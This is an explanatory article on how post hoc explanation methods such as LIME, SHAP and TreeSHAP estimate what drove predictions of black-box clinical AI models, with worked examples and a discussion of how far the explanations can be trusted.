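# Statistical and approximate explanations of black-box clinical AI: how they work and how far they can be trusted

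## Black-box predictions in medicine and the explanations added afterwards

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns information about a patient into an estimate, such as the risk of dying within 30 days or the likelihood that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Researchers build most newer models by machine learning, in which software fits the model to a large set of past cases with known outcomes. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the output but can't follow the computation behind it in a usable form. Developers and researchers therefore often run a second procedure on the finished model to estimate which measurements or parts of an image drove its output. The result, called a post hoc explanation, is itself an estimate with its own sources of error.

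### What the models take in and put out

eCARTv5 is a score for hospital wards, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that flags patients who are getting worse. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, gave the model 97 inputs, among them age, vital signs, laboratory values, nursing records and recent trends. Each new entry in the patient's record produces a fresh estimate of the risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage risk. When the team tested it on records of about 1.8 million admissions, only 9% of the scores at or above 93 came before such an event.

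Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which reads chest X-rays, is a typical product for images. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports that the software gives a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings, along with a heat map, a coloured overlay marking where the finding lies. Some products show less. At the hospital studied in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, the software hChestXR counted scores above 50 as positive, and the researchers had no access to scores of 50 or below.

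The main obstacle to reading these models is their complexity rather than secrecy, since an engineer with the files could print every number in them. eCARTv5 consists of gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees whose outputs are added together, so the effect of a fast respiratory rate depends on the patient's other values. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* describes Lunit's software as a deep convolutional network. Such a network passes the pixels through many layers of weighted sums, typically with millions of weights, and no single weight stands for "fluid around the lung".

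The Modified Early Warning Score, by contrast, is an older ward score that staff can work out by hand by adding up points, so the calculation itself explains the result. It was less accurate than eCARTv5 in the eCARTv5 study. Given one moment that preceded a deterioration and one that did not, eCARTv5 scored the first higher about 83% of the time, and the hand-calculated score did so about 70% of the time. The gap between black-box and readable models is not always so large, and some researchers would use readable models wherever they perform comparably.

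### Confidence in the prediction, confidence in the explanation

Suppose the software gives a film 80% for pneumonia and the heat map glows over an opacity in the right lung. "80% sure of pneumonia" is a statement about the patient. A CT scan can bear it out or refute it, and over many patients a hospital can check the model's calibration, that is, whether about 80% of the films with that score really show pneumonia. (Researchers often skip the check. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found calibration results in only 38 of 75 studies of intensive-care sepsis models.)

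Explaining a pneumonia score as "probably because of this opacity" makes a claim about the software, which a CT scan cannot test. The patient may have pneumonia even if the score came from something else in the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, reports that pneumonia models have relied on signs of portable imaging, which reflect how the hospital took the image rather than what was in the lung.

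Uncertainty quantification estimates how uncertain the 80% is. One common technique, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Another compares the answers of several separately trained networks. Wide variation is a good reason to send the film to a human reader, but it doesn't show which part of the film mattered.

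### Whose question an explanation answers

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all patients. Churpek and colleagues published one for eCARTv5, in which the most important inputs were the highest respiratory rate in the past 24 hours, the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving, the lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours and the heart rate. A nurse responding to an alert needs a local explanation, which concerns one prediction for one patient.

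Most local explanations for tabular data are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average predicted risk is 10%. This average is the baseline against which the method measures each contribution. One patient's predicted risk is 15%. Age contributes +2 percentage points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1, which add up to the difference of 5.

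These numbers describe associations in the model, so lowering the patient's blood pressure would not necessarily reduce their real risk by four points. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a risk model that had learned to treat asthma as protective because patients with asthma had received more aggressive care. A correct explanation of that model would show asthma lowering the predicted risk.

Clinicians usually have to decide whether to act on an alert, look again or set it aside. Patients have to decide whether to accept care that an AI system helped plan, and the radiology review suggests that example cases, or accounts of what would have to change for the prediction to be different, may suit them better than plots. Developers want to know whether to repair a model or scrap it, and MIT News' plain-language guide *Explained* gives debugging as one of the main uses of explanations. Regulators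 have to judge whether users get enough information to use a product safely, which does not necessarily require an explanation of each case.

### Why an explanation is only likely

Part of the doubt comes from sampling. SHAP, the most common attribution method in clinical papers, estimates Shapley values, which are each input's average effect on the prediction over all orders in which inputs could be added. Calculating these by brute force for 97 inputs would require about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations per input. Some types of model, including trees, allow shortcuts, but general-purpose versions of SHAP sample the combinations, so results can differ between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated runs on the same cases, using 100 background records to fill in "absent" inputs. For a neural network on a diabetes dataset of 392 records, the set of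 three top-ranked inputs changed by more than a reference level in 30% of comparisons. The leading input stayed first in about 96 to 97% of runs, so most of the changes were lower in the ranking. On a much larger credit dataset, even the leading input differed in 43% of comparisons.

A short list of contributions is a simple description of a complicated function, so it can be inaccurate even with more sampling. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 1,189 heart-disease records. Its predicted risk rose slowly with ST depression (a change in the heart tracing during exercise) up to 2 mm, then steeply, then levelled off beyond 3 mm. A straight line fitted around 2 mm misdescribes the model for patients on either side. LIME, the other widely used method for tabular data, carries this kind of risk by design because it feeds the model altered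 copies of the patient's data, called perturbations, and fits a simple surrogate model to the outputs.

The explanation also depends on choices the analyst makes beforehand, such as the baseline. The patient's 15% risk is high against a baseline of 10%, but if the baseline were an intensive-care average of 30%, the explanation would have to show why the risk is so low. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing the background records into cluster averages made reruns agree much better. On the credit data, though, the top three inputs then differed markedly from those obtained with the full background in 78 to 90% of comparisons. The way the analyst encodes the inputs matters too. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), sorting numerical inputs into bins substantially changed some explanations without changing the predictions, although the very top of the ranking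 stayed the same.

The choice of explanation method can matter more. For one patient in the heart-disease data, whose predicted risk was low, SHAP gave the type of chest pain the largest downward contribution, −0.15. A LIME-style explanation of the same prediction gave it only −0.02 and ranked the absence of exercise-induced angina first, at −0.13. Both may be calculated correctly, because SHAP compares the patient with the average patient, while LIME describes how the model behaves for cases close to this one. Explanations of text models also disagree. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five explanation methods on one model that sorts medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME were among the pairs that agreed most, but their mean agreement was only 0.31, where 1 means complete agreement.

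Finally, the model in use is one of many that would have done about as well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that it holds for a wide variety of datasets. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained networks of the same design on resampled versions of the Framingham heart data (4,434 people, six predictors). SHAP ranked systolic and diastolic blood pressure as the two most important predictors in one network and the two least important in some of the others. Some of that difference may be noise in SHAP, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that differing attributions do not prove differing mechanisms. Still, an explanation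 can describe one model correctly and be a poor guide to what matters in the disease, and a hospital that retrains its model on next year's patients may see the listed reasons change even though the disease has not.

### Faithful, plausible and stable

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. The radiology review mentions models for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) that relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The drain is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the disease. A heat map that highlighted the drain would be faithful but implausible, and very useful because it would reveal the shortcut. If the map highlighted the edge of the collapsed lung instead, it would look right, and a user looking at it could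 not tell it from a faithful map of a sound model. Faithfulness is hard to check because, as the computer scientist Yilun Zhou explains in the MIT News guide, one would have to compare the explanation with the model's real workings, which the user does not know.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or when the input changes slightly. If a potassium reading of 4.1 instead of 4.0 moves "age" from fifth place to first among the reasons for a sepsis alert, the explanation is unstable. Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful, because a method can return the same wrong explanation every time.

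A high risk score is weak evidence that the explanation shown with it is reliable. In the study of medical abstracts, explanations were largely more stable where the model was more confident, and Hwang and colleagues also found that explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more. But predictions above 90% or below 10% sometimes had explanations that shifted by at least the reference level, and on the large credit dataset, several types of model had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

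### Which methods clinical papers use

The choice of explanation method depends largely on the type of data. Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues reviewed 36 studies from 2020 to 2025 in *Explainable AI in healthcare* and found SHAP in 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11, with many studies using more than one. Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from signals in the last convolutional layer of an image network, dominated in imaging, while SHAP and LIME dominated for tabular data. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports the same division. The 36 studies are a selected group, because the reviewers included "Grad-CAM" and "SHAP" in their search terms and accepted only papers that explained their models.

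Reviews that start from a disease or a field give a better idea of how common explanations are, and their figures vary widely. Mazza and colleagues found some form of explanation in 64 of their 75 sepsis studies, most often SHAP and usually as a global ranking, which is of limited help for an individual patient. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explicit approach to explanation in only 16 of 169 studies, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in 40 of 213. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which covers photographs of the mouth, found explanations in 47 of 127 studies, 31 of which used Grad-CAM.

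SHAP is the most common explanation method in some areas of health research but not in others. Of the 121 studies in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 61 used an explanation method; 45 of these gave feature-importance rankings and nine used SHAP. By contrast, 21 of the 22 studies with explanations in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* used SHAP, and their number rose sharply in 2025.

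Far fewer researchers test explanations than publish them. None of the articles in *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* measured faithfulness or stability. The radiology review cites a count of 490 deep-learning studies from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations and one used a formal measure of their quality.

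## How LIME and SHAP estimate what drove a prediction

LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of the patient's data and then summarise the outputs as a sum of contributions, one for each input. A simple invented model, for example, estimates the risk of dying in hospital from two signs, low blood pressure and a high level of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The estimated risk is 10% for patients with neither sign, 20% for those with either one alone and 60% for those with both. The patient whose prediction needs explaining has both.

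### LIME: a simple model fitted around one patient

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only the model's outputs, so it can explain a neural network or a set of decision trees.

LIME starts from a description of the case as a list of components that a person can understand and software can switch on or off. These are words in a text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. In the example they are the two signs, and switching one off means replacing it with a normal value. The software then makes perturbations by switching off random selections of components, and runs the black box on each altered copy. The example needs no sampling because two signs allow only four different copies. When Ribeiro and colleagues timed the method with 5,000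 copies, explaining one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

Each copy then gets a weight that depends on how close it is to the real case:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the patient, z is the altered copy and D is a measure of the distance between them. The analyst chooses σ, the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, the software looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

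Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

For each copy, f(z) is the black box's output and g(z′) is the simple model's prediction from the copy's on/off list. The formula squares the difference between the two and weights it by π, so errors on copies near the patient count most. The last term, Ω, penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the explanation to at most K components. Their software selects these components with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then uses weighted least squares to fit the coefficients that make up the explanation.

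If all four copies of the patient count equally, the best-fitting sum is 2.5% plus 25 points for each sign present. It gives 52.5% for the patient, where the model's output is 60%, and 27.5% for a copy with one sign, where the output is 20%. No simple sum can match all four outputs, because the first sign adds 10 points and the second adds 40.

LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the copies. If each removed sign halves the weight, the patient's own record has a weight of 1, the two copies with one sign have 1/2 each, and the copy with neither has 1/4. The coefficients then rise to 30 points per sign, and the prediction for the patient improves to 56.7%. With a narrower kernel, the coefficients approach 40, the drop in the model's output when one sign is removed from this patient's record. An analyst can therefore get any figure from 25 to nearly 40 for lactate by changing σ, and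 nothing in the model or the data determines the right value. The limit on length can also make the explanation misleading. With K set to 1, LIME would list one of the two signs and drop the other, although both affect the model's output equally.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing users the result. They also noted that the choice of components limits what an explanation can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of image patches cannot show that the tone is the reason, because it covers the whole picture.

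LIME had early success in finding bad models. One text classifier in the paper sorted discussion-group posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class. The paper also illustrates LIME with a flu diagnosis, in which sneezing and headache count for flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it, but this example was not tested on patients.

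### Shapley values: averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way, in game theory, to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace their use for individual predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose work came before SHAP. In this use, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's prediction and a baseline.

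The calculation needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are available. In the example, an unavailable sign counts as absent. That makes v equal to 10% for the empty set, 20% for either sign alone and 60% for both. For a model with M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the set. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the inputs arrive in random order.

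Two signs can be added in two orders. If lactate is added first, it raises the output from 10% to 20%, a contribution of 10 points. If it is added after low blood pressure, it raises the output from 20% to 60%, a contribution of 40 points. Lactate's average contribution is therefore 25 points, and the same calculation gives 25 for blood pressure. The two averages add up to the full 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

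Four properties single out this way of dividing the credit, and Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set them out:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every set get equal credit.
- Dummy player: an input that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
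- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two others, so are its contributions.

Only the Shapley value has all four properties. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, reached the same formula from a slightly different list. That list includes consistency, which means that if the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit must not fall. These proofs assume a value function, which defines what the output would be without a given input, and they don't establish how to choose it.

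The division can also hide how a model works. Suppose a second model gave 35% for either sign alone, so that each sign added 25 points. A third might give 60% for either sign alone, so that having both added nothing more. All three models give 10% for neither sign and 60% for both, and each sign has a Shapley value of 25 in all of them. Yet if the lactate entry changed to normal, the output would drop to 20% in the original model and 35% in the additive one, but stay at 60% in the third.

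### KernelSHAP: LIME's regression with other weights

Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation of Shapley values generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper, avoids the full calculation by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does. A copy that keeps k of the M inputs gets the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

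where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and no penalty for complexity, the coefficients of the fit are the Shapley values. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, write LIME and KernelSHAP as one objective and locate the main difference in the weights. LIME's come from a distance that the analyst picks, and as Lundberg and Lee showed, the resulting explanation can break consistency or fail to add up to the prediction.

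KernelSHAP gives the most weight to copies that keep almost none or almost all of the patient's inputs, so the weight does not simply fall with distance from the patient. With ten inputs, a copy that keeps only one gets as much weight as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. The weight is infinite for a copy that keeps none or all of the inputs, which in practice forces the fit to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the patient. In the two-sign example, the contributions must therefore add up to 50 points, and the closest fit to the two remaining copies divides those points equally between the signs.

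| Signs present | Model's output | Fit with equal weights | Fit with weight halving per sign removed | KernelSHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 2.5% | −3.3% | 10% |
| One | 20% | 27.5% | 26.7% | 35% |
| Both | 60% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60% |
| Points per sign | | 25 | 30 | 25 |

KernelSHAP reproduces the patient's 60% exactly, but its sum is 15 points too high for a patient with one sign. The method forces the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the simple model describes the black box well elsewhere. The equal-weight fit also gives 25 points per sign, but only because there are two inputs. With three or more, equal weights give the Banzhaf value, which generally divides credit differently.

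When a model has many inputs, KernelSHAP and LIME both use only a sample of the possible altered copies, so their results depend partly on chance. In one case from COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, Slack and colleagues show that LIME gave contradictory rankings with 100 copies and with 2,000. Their versions of both methods attach a credible interval to each input's contribution.

### TreeSHAP: exact values for tree models

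Many clinical risk scores, including eCARTv5, consist of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a method for such models that needs no sampling. A decision tree takes each patient through a series of questions to an end point, or leaf, that holds a prediction. To find v(S), TreeSHAP follows the patient's own branch wherever a question concerns an input in S. At any other question, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it.

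Doing this separately for every set would take as long as the original formula. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and records, at every branch, what proportion of the sets of each size would reach it, because the Shapley weights depend on set size. By the linearity property, an input's contribution to the whole model is the sum of its contributions to the individual trees. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, whereas the direct method's running time doubles with every additional input. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later made the running time proportional to the depth rather than to its square.

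The 2018 paper also shows why consistency matters. In one small tree, the output is 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. A second tree uses the same rule but adds 10 points for cough, so cough matters more than fever. An older method for explaining trees, which follows only the order of the questions in the tree, gave fever more credit than cough in the second tree, while TreeSHAP ranked them correctly.

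Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and told them that having both symptoms raised a person's risk from 20 to 80. When asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, most people split them evenly, as SHAP does. This is evidence that people find the even split natural, but it doesn't show that they would learn from it that the tree requires both symptoms.

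SHAP interaction values, from the same paper, recover some of that information by separating what an input contributes by itself from what it contributes jointly with each other input. For the lactate and blood pressure model, the result is 10 points for lactate, 10 for blood pressure and 30 for the combination, so most of the effect is joint. The explanation is much longer, however, because it includes every pair of inputs, and a model with 97 inputs has 4,656 pairs.

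### What replaces a missing input

Most models can't run with a missing lactate result, so the software has to fill in a value. The calculation so far used a normal one. SHAP more often takes values from other patients' records and averages the outputs, which also changes the baseline. If the four combinations of signs were equally common, the average output would be 27.5%, and each sign would get 16.25 points instead of 25.

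SHAP can fill in the inputs outside the set with other patients' values in two main ways. Conditional filling takes values from patients who resemble this one on the inputs already in the set. Independent filling, also called marginal or interventional, takes them from any patient. The two methods agree when the inputs are unrelated, but clinical measurements are usually related.

A second invented model shows how much they can differ. It uses only lactate, although the record also contains creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function. The model's output is 50% when lactate is high and 10% otherwise. Lactate is high in 40% of all patients, so the average output is 26%. Among patients with high creatinine, lactate is high in 80%. The patient has high lactate and high creatinine. The output is 50%, so there are 24 percentage points above the average to explain.

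With conditional filling, knowing only that creatinine is high raises the expected output from 26% to 42%, because 80% of such patients have high lactate. Creatinine gets 16 points when it is added first and 0 when it is added after lactate, for an average of 8. Lactate gets the remaining 16 of the 24 points. With independent filling, the creatinine result has no effect on the borrowed lactate values, so the expected output stays at 26%. Creatinine then gets 0 points and lactate gets all 24.

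Independent filling has a different weakness, which is that it can create impossible patients. It can combine one patient's systolic blood pressure of 85 with another's diastolic pressure of 110, although diastolic pressure is by definition the lower of the two. The training data contain no such patient, so the model's output may be arbitrary, yet it still enters the average. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with a model that multiplies two inputs. If those inputs are always both 0 or both 1 in real patients, the model gives the same outputs for them as one that uses the first input alone. Yet independent filling with a baseline of zero splits the credit evenly between the inputs in the first model and gives it all to the first input in the second. The explanations differ only because independent filling also tests the models on patients with one input at 0 and the other at 1, who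 don't exist.

### True to the model or true to the data

Aas and colleagues argue for conditional filling because they think v(S) should be the best estimate of the model's output for someone who knows only the inputs in S. A doctor who knew only that the patient's creatinine was high would do better to guess 42% than 26%. The original KernelSHAP fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, and they warn that its explanations can be very wrong when inputs are correlated, even for a linear model. They extended it with several ways to estimate the conditional distribution, and in simulations their versions came closer to the true conditional Shapley values. This shows that the estimates work, but not that conditional values are the right target.

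Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject that target. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask how the output changes when someone sets an input to a particular value. Setting one input in the software leaves the others unchanged, however the measurements are related in the body, and independent filling describes that operation. In their main example, which has the same structure as the creatinine case except that the two inputs always agree, conditional filling gives half of the credit to the input that the model does not use. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used independent filling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the correct method and that attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

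In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether to use conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional values gave some of the credit for the predictions to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it is correlated with the inputs. This is misleading as a description of the model's formula, but it can help an auditor check whether a model depends indirectly on something its developers left out, such as ethnicity.

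Chen and colleagues then compared the two methods on two tasks. The first used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they reset up to ten of the highest-ranked inputs to their average values and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the independent ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because for a linear model, independent filling measures exactly how much the output changes when an input is reset to its average.

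The second task was to find genes that influence a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. Conditional values spread the credit back over the group and recovered more of the true genes. Another remedy is to change the model. When the team fitted an elastic net, a type of regression that keeps correlated genes together, independent filling spread the credit too.

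Independent filling is the better default for telling a nurse why an alert went off, because the nurse is asking about the model. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for most uses of explainable AI. Conditional values are better for research into the disease, provided the reader knows that an input may receive credit because it is correlated with another. They are harder to obtain, because they require estimating how every set of inputs relates to the rest. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use them as ongoing.

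*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, in which the analyst supplies a diagram of which inputs influence which. The result is reliable only if the diagram is correct. Creatinine would get its 8 points if the diagram showed it raising lactate, but none if the diagram showed poor circulation raising both.

Readers of clinical papers often can't tell which version of SHAP a study used. The original TreeSHAP uses the training patients' paths through the tree, which captures only some of the correlation between inputs. In the creatinine example, it would give creatinine a value of zero, because the tree doesn't use creatinine. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP fill in missing inputs independently of the known ones by default, which can exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs. Two papers that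 report "SHAP values" for the same kind of model may therefore be reporting different quantities.

How clear an explanation seems is a poor guide to choosing how to fill in missing inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing input separately, although this produces even more impossible combinations than taking them all from one record.

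### An early system for the operating theatre

One of the first clinical uses of this approach was Prescience, a system that warns anaesthetists of hypoxaemia, or low oxygen in the blood, during surgery. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues trained and tested it on records of 53,126 procedures from two hospitals. A journal version, *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*, appeared in 2018. During an operation, the model uses 3,905 inputs to estimate the risk that oxygen saturation will drop to 92% or lower within five minutes.

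To explain an estimate, the software groups related inputs, such as the various running averages of one measurement, and calculates a Shapley value for each group. It fills in missing inputs from 20 typical records that summarise the whole dataset. It calculates contributions in log-odds, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying odds. One display listed odds multipliers of 0.75 for a normal pulse, 1.4 for shallow breaths, 1.9 for a high body mass index and 1.2 for everything else, which together make the odds 2.4 times the typical level. This is easy to misread as 2.4 times the risk. If the typical risk were 1%, the patient's would be about 2.4%, but if it were 30%, the patient's would be about 51%.

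The team checked the explanations against a simpler calculation, in which they replaced one group of inputs with values from other patients and recorded the change in output. The results agreed closely for two measurements, exhaled carbon dioxide and the oxygen concentration the patient was breathing (R² of 0.92 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Both calculations fill in values without regard to the patient's other inputs, so their agreement is only weak evidence that impossible combinations did not distort the results. The explanations also showed that, before surgery, the predicted risk depended strongly on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. The researchers thought this unsurprising, because one hospital was a major trauma centre.

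Five anaesthetists estimated risks from recorded operations, with Prescience's help on about half of the cases. For the five-minute warnings, they ranked a case with hypoxaemia above one without it 66% of the time unaided and 78% of the time with help, while Prescience alone did so 81% of the time. For estimates made before surgery, the figures were 60%, 76% and 83%. When the doctors moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were wrong more often than right. In the assisted cases they saw the risk and the explanation together, so the improvement may have come entirely from the risk figure. The paper extrapolates from these recorded cases to estimate that such help could let US anaesthetists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year.

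In October 2018 the University of Washington, where the researchers worked, said Prescience was not quite ready for operating rooms. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) found that SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesiology. However, the prediction models themselves remain largely unused at the bedside.

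### Reading a SHAP plot for one patient

A single patient's explanation is usually shown as a waterfall plot, in which bars lead from the average prediction to the patient's own. Padmanabhan and colleagues drew one for the heart-disease patient whose type of chest pain contributed −0.15. The slope of the ST segment on the heart tracing contributed +0.14, which almost cancels this, and all the bars add up to −0.19. Padmanabhan and colleagues also describe the result as a risk about 36% lower than the average patient's. Both figures are correct, the first as an absolute difference and the second as a relative one, and together they imply an average prediction of about 53%. More than half of the people in that dataset had heart disease, so a patient well below this average may still be at high risk by the standards of a general clinic.

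For the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, the plot would start at 10%, add two bars of 25 points each and end at 60%. The lactate bar means that high lactate raised the model's output by 25 points on average across the two orders in which the signs could be added to a patient with neither. Changing the lactate entry to normal would lower the output to 20%, a drop of 40 points rather than 25. Neither figure predicts the effect of treatment.

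A bar of zero does not mean that the patient is healthy in that respect. In the creatinine example, independent filling gives creatinine no credit, even though the patient's kidneys may be failing. Conditional filling gives it 8 points, but a doctor would be mistaken to conclude that the software had considered the kidneys. In the lactate and blood pressure example, the bars would still lead to 60% if the patient's true risk were 20%.

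## Explanations that come with probabilities: intervals, significance tests and rules

A LIME coefficient or a SHAP bar is a single figure without a margin of error. Researchers have several ways to attach a probability to an explanation, and "95%" can mean quite different things depending on the method. The table gives typical statements, most with figures from the examples below.

| Statement | What the probability refers to |
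|---|---|
| Lactate adds 25 points (95% interval 24 to 26) | Where the same method's figure would settle with unlimited altered copies |
| Low blood pressure raises the output (p = 0.04) | How often a result this high would occur if knowing the blood pressure made no difference to the output |
| The highlighted region differs from a healthy scan (p = 0.0002) | How often image noise alone would produce such a difference in a region chosen this way |
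| "High lactate" is enough for the alarm (precision 0.7) | The share of cases with high lactate in which the alarm sounds |
| Creatinine's importance, with a 95% prediction interval | Where its importance would lie in another model that is about as accurate |

None of these figures is the probability that the patient will deteriorate, or that the explanation is correct.

### Intervals around a contribution

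BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Slack and colleagues developed, use the same weighted regressions as LIME and KernelSHAP but add a statistical model of the black box's outputs. For an altered copy z of the patient's data, the model is

f(z) = φ·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

Here φ·z is the sum of the contributions of the inputs that are switched on in that copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The error term ε is the part of the output that the sum doesn't account for, modeled as normally distributed noise with a larger variance for copies with less weight. The unknowns φ and σ² have the priors φ ~ N(0, σ²I) and σ² ~ Inv-χ²(n₀, σ₀²). Slack and colleagues set n₀ and σ₀² close to zero so that the prior for σ² has little influence.

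After the black box has run on the copies, Bayes' rule gives the posterior distribution, which describes how likely different contributions are in light of the outputs:

φ | σ², Z, Y ~ N(φ̂, Vσ²), with V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀΠY

Z has one row for each copy, Y holds the outputs, Π holds the weights on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. The centre, φ̂, equals the LIME or KernelSHAP estimate with the same weights. V shrinks as the number of copies grows. The software draws many values of φ from the posterior and reports the range that contains 95% of them as the 95% credible interval.

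The method assesses the misfit separately. The posterior distribution of ε is a Student's t distribution centred on zero, and Slack and colleagues use its height at zero to score how well the simple sum matches the black box near the patient. A higher score means smaller errors. The score is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so it is not the probability that the explanation is right.

A first batch of S copies is enough to estimate how many more the analyst needs:

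G = 4s² / (π̄ · [W/1.96]²) − S

In this formula s² is the weighted squared error of the fit, π̄ is the average weight, W is the target distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. W equals 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the interval's width, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. If an analyst has run 50 copies, with a squared error of 0.04 and an average weight of 0.5, a target of W = 0.1 (an interval of ±0.1) requires about 73 more copies, and W = 0.05 requires about 442 more. On images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimated number of extra copies ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target and reached 20,000 for stricter ones.

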